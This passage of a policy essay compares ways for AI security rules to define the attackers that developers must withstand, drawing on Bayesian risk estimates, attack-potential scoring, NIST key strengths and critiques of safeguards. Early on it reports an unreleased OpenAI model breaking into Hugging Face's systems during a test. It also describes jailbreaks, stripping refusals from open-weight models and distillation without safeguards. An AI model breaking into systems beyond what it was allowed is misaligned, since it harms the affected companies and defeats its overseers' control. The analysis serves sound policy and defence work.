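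In a worse case that summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A trigger based on a model's abilities works only if someone recognises those abilities in time.

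Reviews tied to set dates or to the developer's own releases will not reliably account for a rival's new model that makes attackers stronger. An immediate review would require a trigger that covers every developer's releases, and none of the six documents explicitly includes one. The EU Code partly addresses this by calling for a review when protections have become materially less effective or when a similar model has been involved in a serious incident.

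OpenAI and Anthropic have clauses about their rivals' models, but for a different purpose. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) quotes a company post saying that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety. If its competitors all have strong protections, it promises to match them. It makes no such promise if some competitors are careless, because waiting would let the least careful developers lead development.

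Under both policies, the company might do less if a rival releases a model carelessly. But the release also gives attackers a strong model, which is a reason to strengthen protection against them. Both responses can make sense, because safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally good one is freely available, while protection against theft and intrusion has to withstand whatever attackers now have. A revision clause should therefore treat safeguards on the model separately from protection against theft and intrusion.

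If any developer's model release could trigger a review, the trigger would need a filter to keep reviews from becoming constant. The Frontier Model Forum suggests choosing which models to study more closely by comparing each one with a reference model to see whether general ability has materially changed. A regulator could adapt this by recording the best model attackers could obtain at the last review, then reviewing the description of the adversary again when they can obtain a clearly better one. This trigger would still miss models that governments keep secret and models stolen without anyone noticing, so the regulator would also need to set a date for the next review in case nothing triggers one sooner.

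### Updating a risk estimate as evidence arrives

Someone still has to judge how much a new model or incident matters. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, propose to turn part of this judgement into a calculation. They argue that companies' thresholds are typically not based on specific threat models, and that thresholds should be numerical "so that we know when we are approaching them".

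The method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts with arrows from each fact to those it affects. Every fact has a table of probabilities. When new evidence changes one fact's probability, the rules of probability determine how much the others should change.

In a hypothetical example, a regulator wants to know how likely a criminal team is to break into a developer's network if it tries, and considers any chance above 15 per cent unacceptable.

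1. The diagram has an arrow from one fact, whether criminals can get an AI model that writes exploits for well-defended software, to another, whether the team breaks in.
2. Experts put the chance that criminals can get such a model at 20 per cent.
3. They estimate that the team would succeed 30 per cent of the time with the model and 5 per cent without it. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, or 10 per cent, which is below the limit.
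4. A new open-weight model then passes a difficult hacking test. Experts think this result had an 80 per cent chance of appearing if criminals can get such a model, and a 20 per cent chance if they can't.
5. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that criminals can get one: (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5.
6. The chance of a break-in becomes 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175, or 17.5 per cent. The developer is now over the limit and has to act.
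7. It adds a defence that halves the success rate of a team with the model, from 30 to 15 per cent. The overall chance returns to 10 per cent.

The limit stayed at 15 per cent while the estimate changed. A developer would know years ahead how much risk the rule allows, but not what it would have to build to stay within the limit.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the experts had begun at 5 per cent in the second step instead of 20, the same test result would have raised the chance of a break-in to only about 9 per cent, and the developer would not have had to act. Two companies could therefore see the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Publishing the starting estimates would at least show outsiders where the companies disagreed.

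Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Phishing is so common that researchers can check their estimates against data. Serious attempts to steal model weights are much rarer, and the victim may never find out, so estimates about them are harder to check. Thieves will also change their approach once they learn which defences a developer has added, which could quickly make the figure entered in the seventh step wrong. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian networks have important limitations and do not propose a single definitive threshold. For weight theft, such a network is probably more useful for deciding when to revisit the description of the adversary than for certifying that a developer is safe.

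### Whether revision can keep up

Critics of revision can point to OpenAI. Constantin reports that most of its framework dates from December 2023 and that the company now says the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI began the rewrite in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names two developments behind its new measures, the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. The Hugging Face incident was an actual break-in, so the revision came too late for that kind of failure. Attackers' methods can also change a great deal between annual reviews. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from 2025. In the first, AI helped a single low-skilled criminal, and in the second, it carried out most of a state-sponsored group's operation.

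One reply is that a company can act before it finishes rewriting its policy. OpenAI's new monitoring has covered Astra's use of tools since 7 August, the day the company announced its concerns. The monitoring should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds roughly 20 per cent to computing costs. The nuclear commission similarly issued interim orders after September 2001.

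Companies can also revise their policies quickly when they want to. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its changelog for those months mostly covers how to define automated research and who reviews or reads the company's risk reports. One update revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, but none added an assumption about attackers' AI. A revision clause should list attackers' AI among the things to check, because it changes fastest and frequent revision doesn't help much if nobody has to look at it.

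A more ambitious reply is to set the adversary ahead of the present threat. A description has to remain adequate until its replacement takes effect. If R is the time between reviews and D the time it takes to build new defences, the developer must be ready for the AI that attackers will have at time t + R + D. With the lag L between regulated models and attackers' models, that is

A(t + R + D) = F(t + R + D − L).

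If R + D is no longer than L, the model on the right-hand side already exists. The developer can then test its defences against today's best model, with that model's safeguards removed, as a stand-in for what criminals will have when the period ends. With reviews every six months and three months to build, this works if the lag is at least nine months.

A shorter lag requires forecasting how good future models will be, which Anthropic has found difficult. Its first policy called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model trained with six times as much effective computing power became dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic said its techniques could not support such confident predictions, and it dropped the fixed figure. If attackers can jailbreak the regulated model itself, the lag is close to zero and there is no stand-in to test against. For buildings, D may be several years,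 so revision suits filters, account checks and software much better than data centres, for which a fixed scale is the better guide.

### When a company writes its own adversary

A company that writes its own reference adversary may leave out the attackers it would struggle to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the scope of ASL-3, the security standard it was preparing for its next models. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

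The reason given in Anthropic's changelog is that the biological threat in question required many people to have an unguarded model, which the company thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, than from theft. Few employees could steal the model anyway. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single thief who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model.

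Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy went further. In the earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The new policy names formidable attackers, including states, but mostly in recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

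Publishing changes to the adversary is a partial safeguard. Outsiders can debate Anthropic's exclusion of insiders only because the company published and explained it. California now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the law doesn't set a minimum attacker that developers must plan for, so a company can comply while openly choosing a weaker one.

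Having a regulator write the description would not remove the pressure either. The nuclear commissioners also trimmed their threat description, but Congress's auditors could examine the drafts and report what had changed. Anthropic's oversight is weaker. Its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's structure. The company must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the trust asks for a review. The yearly outside check on the policy covers procedure but not substance.

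A better answer is to let companies fill in the details above a public minimum. The EU Code does this to a limited extent. A company that signs it must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. The company still decides how skilled to assume these attackers are, and the minimum does not require it to consider state attackers. A stricter version could also set the attackers' skill, budget and AI tools, and specify which events trigger a review of those assumptions, so that no company could postpone a review it expected to lose. Anthropic itself writes that its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must make a case for safety and which cases are good enough.

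## The case for defining attackers by the AI they can use

To update a fixed reference adversary, a regulator has to notice that attackers have improved, open a review and finish it in time. A moving definition avoids these steps because it ties the attacker's tools to what is available, for example the best AI model that anyone can download on the day of the test. When someone publishes a better model, the same wording describes a stronger attacker, and the developer has to meet a higher standard.

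If a rule defines attackers by the AI they can use, the required level of protection rises as AI improves unless officials intervene, so people who want less protection have to make the case for it. When officials must revise the level themselves, delay favours weak protection, because the level stays where it is until they raise it, and companies can argue for more time or, as the nuclear industry did, for a milder attacker.

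Such a rule also accounts for rivals' releases, which none of the six policies and laws compared earlier explicitly treats as a reason for review.

Defining attackers by the AI they can use would also fill a gap in RAND's scale, which doesn't specify whether the ten professionals of OC3 have the tools of 2024 or today's. A regulator could keep RAND's headcounts, budgets and durations and let only A(t), the ability of the attacker's AI, change over time. Testers could then recreate the attacker by hiring the specified professionals and giving them that AI.

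A grace period would make the changing standard easier to plan for. If a new model counted toward the standard only three months after its release, developers would have that long to prepare, but attackers could use the model from the first day.

### Why a model's name is not enough

How well a model attacks depends heavily on the software around it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested 18 American and Chinese models as unsupervised attackers against a live, defended company network and scored them using the network's logs. Each model controlled one machine and issued commands one at a time, with no supporting software. On the firm's index, which averages skill at finding software flaws with progress through an intrusion, Claude Mythos scored 80 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13. But Claude Sonnet rivalled Claude Mythos when the testers gave it an attack harness, which is software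 that supplies a model with tools, memory and feedback.

Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits from alarming results, and it concedes that it does not know how far open-weight or Chinese models would get with harnesses tuned to them. Even so, a regulator whose rule names only a model could end up testing against an attacker much weaker than the real one. The regulator would do better to let the test team build the strongest system it can around the model, within a fixed budget for staff and computing. It also has to decide whether the team may train the model further, as a criminal with a downloaded copy could.

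There are four natural ways to specify which AI the attacker has, ranging from AI that anyone can download to AI that a developer keeps to itself. These are logical options more than rival proposals. None of the six policies and laws defines its attackers in any of these ways, though some existing practices come close.

### The best open-weight model

Here the developer must withstand a team with the strongest model anyone can download. Testers would remove its safeguards, then use it to look for jailbreaks for the regulated model and for ways into the developer's network.

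A university, an auditor or the regulator itself could do this. They would need the developer's permission to attack its systems, but could use the attacking model without asking anyone. This version is the easiest to check because a second team could repeat the test years later with an identical copy of that model.

Requiring tests with open-weight models would set a meaningful minimum, though real attackers may have something better. About two-thirds of the models in Booz Allen's test, including both open and closed ones, reliably got into the network without stolen credentials. But on the harder task of finding a real, previously unseen flaw in production software, only Anthropic's closed models succeeded, and only Claude Mythos 5 understood the flaw well enough to exploit it. In August 2026, a test with open-weight models alone would probably have missed that kind of attack. The requirement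 would also stop rising if companies stopped publishing the weights of strong models, even while the models on sale kept improving.

Amazon's cyber threshold comes closest to this approach in current policy, but it compares Amazon's model with public tools to measure what the model adds, not to decide which attackers Amazon should be able to stop.

### The best model on public sale

Criminals can also pay for an account, so a stricter rule would give the test team the best model on the market. That model would have its safeguards on, so the attacker's strength would depend on how much help the team could get from it. In Booz Allen's test, OpenAI's general model refused a task that involved stealthy intrusion, but the company's specialised cyber model carried it out. The regulator would have to decide which products count and whether the team may use jailbreaks.

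Outside testers could run this test, but they would probably need help from the seller, because its monitoring should cut off anyone using the model to break into a network. The seller may compete with the company under review. It can also change or withdraw its model at any time, so another team may not be able to repeat the result.

It has also become less clear what counts as "on public sale". When OpenAI announced that it would release Astra, it planned to limit the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A definition based on what the public can buy would leave out those capabilities, even though an attacker could gain access to them by stealing a trusted tester's account.

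Timing is a more basic problem. If the model under review is the strongest yet, the best model on sale before its release is from the previous generation. After the release, attackers can use the new model itself, so the developer would have passed the review against a weaker attacker than it now faces.

### The regulated model without its safeguards

The regulator can fix the timing and close the capability gap by giving the attacker the model under review, in a version that doesn't refuse requests. Testers would use this copy to search for jailbreaks in the normal version and for flaws in the systems that store the weights. The burden also grows with the danger, since a company with a less capable model has to defend against a less capable attacker. A company far behind the frontier might have a model weaker than the best open-weight model, so the rule should use whichever of the two is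 stronger.

Only the developer, or evaluators it gives access to, could run such a test. They should probably run it on the developer's premises, because each extra copy of an unguarded model gives attackers another chance to steal it.

Taken literally, this definition is circular. An attacker who already has the model without its safeguards has no reason to jailbreak it, and one who has the weights has no reason to steal them. The definition makes more sense if the unguarded copy represents an equally capable model from another source. For example, a criminal might have a rival company's model that is excellent at hacking but refuses all questions about dangerous biology, and use it to attack a model with more knowledge. The EU Code comes close to this definition by requiring companies to consider their own models' abilities.

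The requirement may also be impossible to meet. Write S(F) for the strength of the attack that a model of ability F makes possible, and P(F) for the protection its developer can build, with the same model's help. The developer passes if

P(F) ≥ S(F).

Attack strength and protection both rise with F. If protection rises faster, stronger models pass more easily. If attack strength starts lower but rises faster, the two are equal at some ability F\*, and no developer can pass with a model beyond that point. The rule would then amount to a ban on stronger models, without anyone having decided on one. A supporter can reply that a developer shouldn't release a model beyond F\* anyway, because its defences would fail against an equally capable attacker. That reply is persuasive only if attackers can get equally capable AI. If they are a year behind, the rule would block models whose defences are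 good enough.

### The developer's strongest unreleased model

Developers often have a better model in testing than the one they sell. Using it as the attacker gives them a preview of what criminals may have later. The previous section showed that a developer can test against an existing model if R + D, the time between reviews plus the time it takes to build defences, is no longer than the lag L. If its internal model is m months ahead of the best released one, the condition relaxes to

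R + D ≤ L + m.

In the earlier example, which needed a lag of nine months, an internal lead of three months would cut that to six.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Partly because of these findings, both companies now plan to finish replacing cryptography in their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected.

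This version would be very hard to check as a legal requirement, though. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. That is sensible, but it means most outsiders can't judge how thoroughly either company searched. A company that uses its best model aggressively would also set itself a harder test than one that barely tries. And no company can test against a rival's secret model, which may be stronger than its own. Unreleased models are probably more useful for early warning. Developers could report what they find to the regulator, and the decision to pass or fail a developer would depend on tests that others can repeat.

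### Scoring the whole attack

Defining attackers by the AI they can use leaves out what AI can't supply, such as physical access to a building. Product security certification combines everything an attack requires into one rating. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards, evaluators rate each possible attack by its "attack potential", a measure of the effort it takes (*Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation*, 2022).

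ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, applies the idea to smartcards in *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), which rates an attack by the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to the product it requires. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), a similar guide for larger hardware, adds the attacker's window of opportunity. Evaluators score each factor and add up the points, so a higher total means a harder attack. The product has to resist every attack whose total is below a set threshold.

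AI would not change all the scores equally:

| Factor | What raises the score | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months of work | Large fall for reading code or trying many variations; little change for physical steps |
| Expertise | Need for rare specialists | Probably the largest fall, unless someone still has to spot the model's mistakes |
| Knowledge | Need for confidential design details | Some fall, if a model can work out a design from the finished software; no change for secrets that leave no trace there |
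| Access | Need for many samples or long contact with the product | Little change for a locked-up device; a fall for online services, if AI can run many accounts at once |
| Equipment | Need for specialised or custom-built tools | A fall for software tools that a model can write; no change for laboratory instruments, and a rise if the model itself is hard to get |

The last entry suggests that an evaluator could avoid choosing between the four definitions by treating AI as equipment. A model anyone can download would get few points, and one that only its developer has would get many.

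On an invented scale, each factor scores up to ten points, and a product must resist every attack that totals less than 20. One attack scores 6 for time, 8 for expertise, 5 for knowledge, 3 for access and 4 for equipment. That totals 26, so the product can pass even if the attack would work. Then a developer builds a model that does most of the specialist work. Time and expertise fall to 3 each, but equipment rises to 10 because hardly anyone can use the model. The total is now 24, and the product still passes. A year later, an open-weight model can do the same work, and equipment falls back to 4. The attack now totals 18, so the product fails, although neither the product nor the threshold has changed.

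This approach handles gradual change well, but assigning the points still requires judgement. Evaluators can examine a smartcard attack in a laboratory, whereas for an attack on an AI company they would have to estimate how much expertise a model replaces. Two evaluators could easily disagree enough to change the result.

### The attacker as an amount of computation

Cryptographers use a simpler measure, the amount of computation an attacker would need to break the protection, and don't try to list who might attack. *Recommendation for Key Management*, from the US standards agency NIST, expresses this as a security strength in bits. Breaking a system with X bits of security takes about as much work as guessing the secret key of an ideal cipher with X-bit keys. There are 2ˣ such keys, and on average an attacker finds the right one after trying half of them, or 2ˣ⁻¹.

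RSA, for example, is a widely used system that depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. NIST estimates that a 1,024-bit RSA key provides at most 80 bits of security, a 2,048-bit key provides 112, and a 3,072-bit key provides 128. An attacker with a million machines that each make a trillion guesses a second would need 2⁷⁹ ÷ 10¹⁸ ≈ 600,000 seconds, or about a week, to break 80 bits of security. Going from 80 to 112 bits multiplies the work by 2³², or about 4.3 billion, so the same attacker would need roughly 80 million years. Someone attacking RSA would factor the large number instead of guessing keys, but NIST matches the key sizes so that the work is comparable.

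As computing gets cheaper, the same money pays for more guesses each year, so NIST retires the weaker strengths. Under its older timetable, reproduced in *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012), NIST accepted 80 bits through 2010, discouraged it from 2011 to 2013 and prohibited it for new protection from 2014. It accepted 112 bits through 2030 and required at least 128 from 2031. A federal agency using RSA therefore had to move from 1,024-bit to 2,048-bit keys by 2014, and could already plan to move to 3,072-bit keys by 2031.

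AI developers would like that much notice, but they lack the two conditions that made it possible. The cost of computing fell steadily enough for NIST to forecast it decades in advance. Defenders also had an easy way to stay ahead of attackers, since doubling the length of an RSA key makes it billions of times harder to break and requires only some extra computing time and memory. Developers know of no comparable way to strengthen a jailbreak filter.

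The drafting technique is easier to copy. Barker and Barker (2025) propose removing the dates from the next edition of NIST's key management guidance and referring readers to a separate document on which algorithms are still acceptable. NIST could then update that document without changing the general guidance. An AI law could likewise refer to a published list of models that attackers can obtain, as long as somebody keeps the list current.

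In *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, Barker and Roginsky (2024) kept the 2031 date for some kinds of cryptography but proposed changing it for digital signatures and the exchange of secret keys. A large quantum computer would threaten the older public-key systems used for both, including RSA, so under the original timetable organisations would have had to move to longer keys and then replace the whole system. The draft would discourage 112-bit security for these uses after 2030 instead of prohibiting it, so that organisations could move directly to algorithms that resist quantum computers.

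NIST's final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), discourages RSA at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and prohibits it after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). That includes the 3,072-bit key that would have met the old standard for 2031. NIST could plan for faster ordinary computers by requiring longer keys, but it needed new algorithms to protect against quantum computers.

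### When AI finds a better method

A computation budget also doesn't account for attackers who find a more efficient way to do the calculation. NIST warns in its guidance that its strength estimates assume "currently known methods" and that new attacks could leave some algorithms "completely insecure".

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) gives an example in which its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to improve attacks on two algorithms, one of them a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected systems in use. The attack on weakened AES was 200 to 1,000 times faster than earlier human work, according to a news report reproduced in Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption*. That speed-up removes about 8 to 10 bits of security, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. If an attacker's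 computing power doubled every two years, hardware alone would take 15 to 20 years to provide the same advantage.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December affect cryptography that protects the internet today. In a joint statement, the companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The protection was therefore weaker than its users believed, whatever computers their attackers had. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They see no immediate threat to the public. Neither the companies nor the government have named the affected standards or disclosed whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents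 no ‘immediate threat’*).

NIST (2026) remains confident in its new quantum-resistant standards, which the companies also describe as unaffected in their statement. But the agency called re-evaluating its projections "both prudent and urgent" because AI is improving so quickly as an analytical tool.

A definition based on AI accounts for new attack methods better than a computation budget does, because testers can have the attacker's model search for new methods as well as use known ones. But a test lasts only a few weeks, and a model that finds nothing in that time may find something the next month. A state or a rival laboratory may already have found it and kept it secret. Restricting access to a discovery slows its spread but does not stop others from making it independently. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge this in their statement, noting that "American labs are not the only research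 labs".

How quickly a defence can be replaced then matters as much as its original strength. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) concludes from the episode that readiness now depends more on agility, the ability to change algorithms quickly, than on faith in any one algorithm. NIST's guidance already requires agencies either to choose algorithms that should last for a system's whole lifetime or to make sure the algorithms are easy to update. A regulator could ask AI developers for something similar, such as proof that they can replace a broken filter within days. That would not help once someone has stolen a model's weights.

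## The case against resting safety on an attacker definition

Fixed, revised and moving definitions all rest on the assumption that a developer can keep out the attacker a rule describes if the description is good enough. The internet security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) disputes this in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, where he writes that it "is not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users". If he is right, developers couldn't stop those users even if a regulator described them perfectly.

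### Why safeguards might fail whatever the definition

Rescorla first considers models that run on a developer's own computers. Neither trained refusals nor filters are fully reliable, because people can phrase a request in countless ways and a model may answer the same request differently each time. Researchers keep finding new jailbreaks while developers build new defences. Rescorla thinks jailbreaking might eventually become hard, but not in the near future, "if ever".

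Even perfect safeguards on these models would not stop attackers from using open-weight models. Anyone who runs their own copy can leave out the filters. Refusals are trained into the weights, but further training can remove them with little loss of ability. Uncensored versions of popular models are already widely available, so an attacker doesn't need AI expertise, only enough money for the computers.

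Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. If someone finds a better way to remove refusals next year, it may work on every copy of a model that passed its tests this year. To certify the safeguards on such a model, a regulator would need to describe every attacker who might ever use it, which is much harder than describing the attackers of the next six months.

Distillation weakens developers' control further. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Chris Meserole (2026) warned that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. If someone then publishes the copy, criminals of all kinds can use it. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying their models, but the technical point doesn't depend on that interest.

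Rescorla concludes that safeguards can at best push well-funded attackers onto open-weight models, where they have to supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results. He wants policy to focus on limiting the damage people can do with AI.

This argument is most convincing for attacks that a single capable group could carry out, because only one group needs to get past the safeguards. It is weaker for harms that grow with the number of people involved. Rescorla himself wants mainstream platforms to restrict AI-generated sexual images of people who haven't consented, since making the images harder to produce could significantly reduce their number. But he also cites research indicating that after one well-known deepfake site closed, activity moved to other sites and didn't fall overall.

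The argument also depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. When a new closed model has a dangerous ability that no open-weight model has, its safeguards still matter until an open-weight model catches up. A safeguard that only delays attackers can be worth having if someone uses the delay well.

### Giving defenders the capability first

Defenders can use the time to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. Meserole called this one of the most effective responses to AI-enabled cyber threats.

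The best-documented attempt is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. About 50 initial partners got access to Claude Mythos Preview and used it to search their own software for flaws. By early June they had found more than 10,000 (Davison 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Rescorla generally doubts that defenders can repair existing software before attackers find the same flaws. He treats Mozilla, which said the model had found 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, as an encouraging exception because it had the model early.

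Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has found, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of it. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and has been openly sceptical of the project.

| Anthropic's ledger | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
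| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

Anthropic recorded only 15 new fixes in those eight weeks. At that rate, fixing the remaining 7,132 public findings would take about 70 years. The true rate is probably much higher, because Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. VulnCheck counted 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. But even at a hundred times the recorded rate, clearing the backlog would take between eight and nine months, and Anthropic is still adding to it.

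Some of the findings also create work without improving security. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner for open-source software. They confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic claims 94.2 per cent of its findings are genuine. Curl is only one project, but these results suggest the figure may overstate how many reports are useful to maintainers.

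VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if early access had worked and users had installed the fixes before attackers found the flaws. The jump in duplicates is more worrying. VulnCheck had warned in September that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover the same flaw. That person could be an attacker, so a head start helps only with the flaws that defenders fix before it ends.

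Anthropic nevertheless expanded a programme in October that gives vetted security professionals its strongest models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that the company merged this programme with Glasswing into three tiers of access. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. The experts in Todd's article consider repair the bottleneck. If they are right, having more people look for bugs will mostly add to the backlog of unfixed ones, unless those people also write and install fixes.

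Vetted access may also fail to reach those who need it most. Meserole expects AI-assisted attacks to hit small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government especially hard. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them because the reward was too small for the effort, and automation reduces the effort. A small water company probably has nobody on staff who could qualify for vetted access or act on what the model found.

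### Slowing down and holding back

Developers could also give defenders more time by building or releasing models more slowly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the industry should improve its models slowly enough that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

Slowing frontier AI development could help with the problem of definitions. In the formula A(t) = F(t − L), attackers' AI trails the best models by a lag L. If the best models improve half as fast and the lag stays the same, attackers' AI will eventually improve half as fast too, and any description of the attacker would then stay accurate for about twice as long. But every developer whose models attackers might use would have to slow down. If one company slows down alone, F may hardly change, because attackers will get their AI from its rivals.

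At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation built on five principles, which include mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. Amodei also wants a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a general slowdown at the frontier. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the two ways Amodei suggests to achieve this slowdown. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training and release of more capable models until their safeguards have improved to match. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer.

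Anthropic chose on its own to postpone the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects from work on advancing the frontier. No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei says he may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

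Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It also restricted its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The training delay still has weeks to run, so it is too early to know how much it will improve safety.

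Amodei calls a halt to development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Among his critics, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Another critic, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the best practice that Anthropic hopes to spread "woefully inadequate", and thinks the company pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety.

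Karpf's objection also counts against doing without attacker definitions. When a company decides that a model is ready, outsiders need a way to check that decision. A published description of the attacker, even an imperfect one, lets them build that attacker and run the test. Without such a description, they have to trust the company's judgement or rely on evaluators with access to its systems, which is presumably one reason Amodei wants such evaluators written into law.

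### Hardening society

Rescorla thinks the most promising approach is to protect attackers' likely targets. For cyberattacks, he would start with critical systems such as hospitals, transport, power and water, and with widely used open-source software that has no large company behind it. Many of these systems and projects have little money for security, so he thinks governments could do a lot by identifying the most important ones and paying to secure them. AI might eventually help by rewriting old software in safer programming languages.

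For chemical and biological weapons, he suggests controlling the ingredients, watching for people who try to buy them, and trying to detect orders for dangerous synthetic material. Nuclear weapons show why this approach is attractive. In one experiment, two physicists with PhDs designed plausible nuclear weapons using only published sources. Getting the nuclear material would have been much harder, so controls on it still work even if AI can explain the design to anyone.

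Physical controls are less promising when the materials are easy to get. Rescorla notes that many ingredients for chemical and biological weapons are readily available, and that difficult and sometimes dangerous laboratory work is a large part of what holds people back. An AI model might supply the knowledge needed for that work. Physical controls are therefore least effective for some of the weapons that AI could most help an attacker make.

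Hardening has an advantage over any reference adversary, because a locked storeroom or a repaired water system protects people regardless of which AI model the attacker used or where it came from. Its main drawback is that it takes a long time. Rescorla recommends labels that prove where a photograph or video came from as a defence against AI-generated fakes, and an industry coalition has already published a standard for them. Yet iPhones don't add the labels, only Google's most recent phones do, and no web browser displays them. Since most genuine pictures have no label, viewers can infer very little from a missing one.

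Resting safety on an attacker definition also shifts costs to hospitals and volunteer programmers, who have to pay for defences they need partly because AI companies built more capable models. A company could then point to their efforts as a reason to spend less on its own safeguards. Amodei's proposals partly address this. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability can't ensure safety by itself.

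Relying on liability would still require a reference adversary, although nobody would have to define it in advance. After an attack, a court would have to decide how much care was reasonable, and therefore which attackers the company should have expected.

### The attackers hidden in the alternatives

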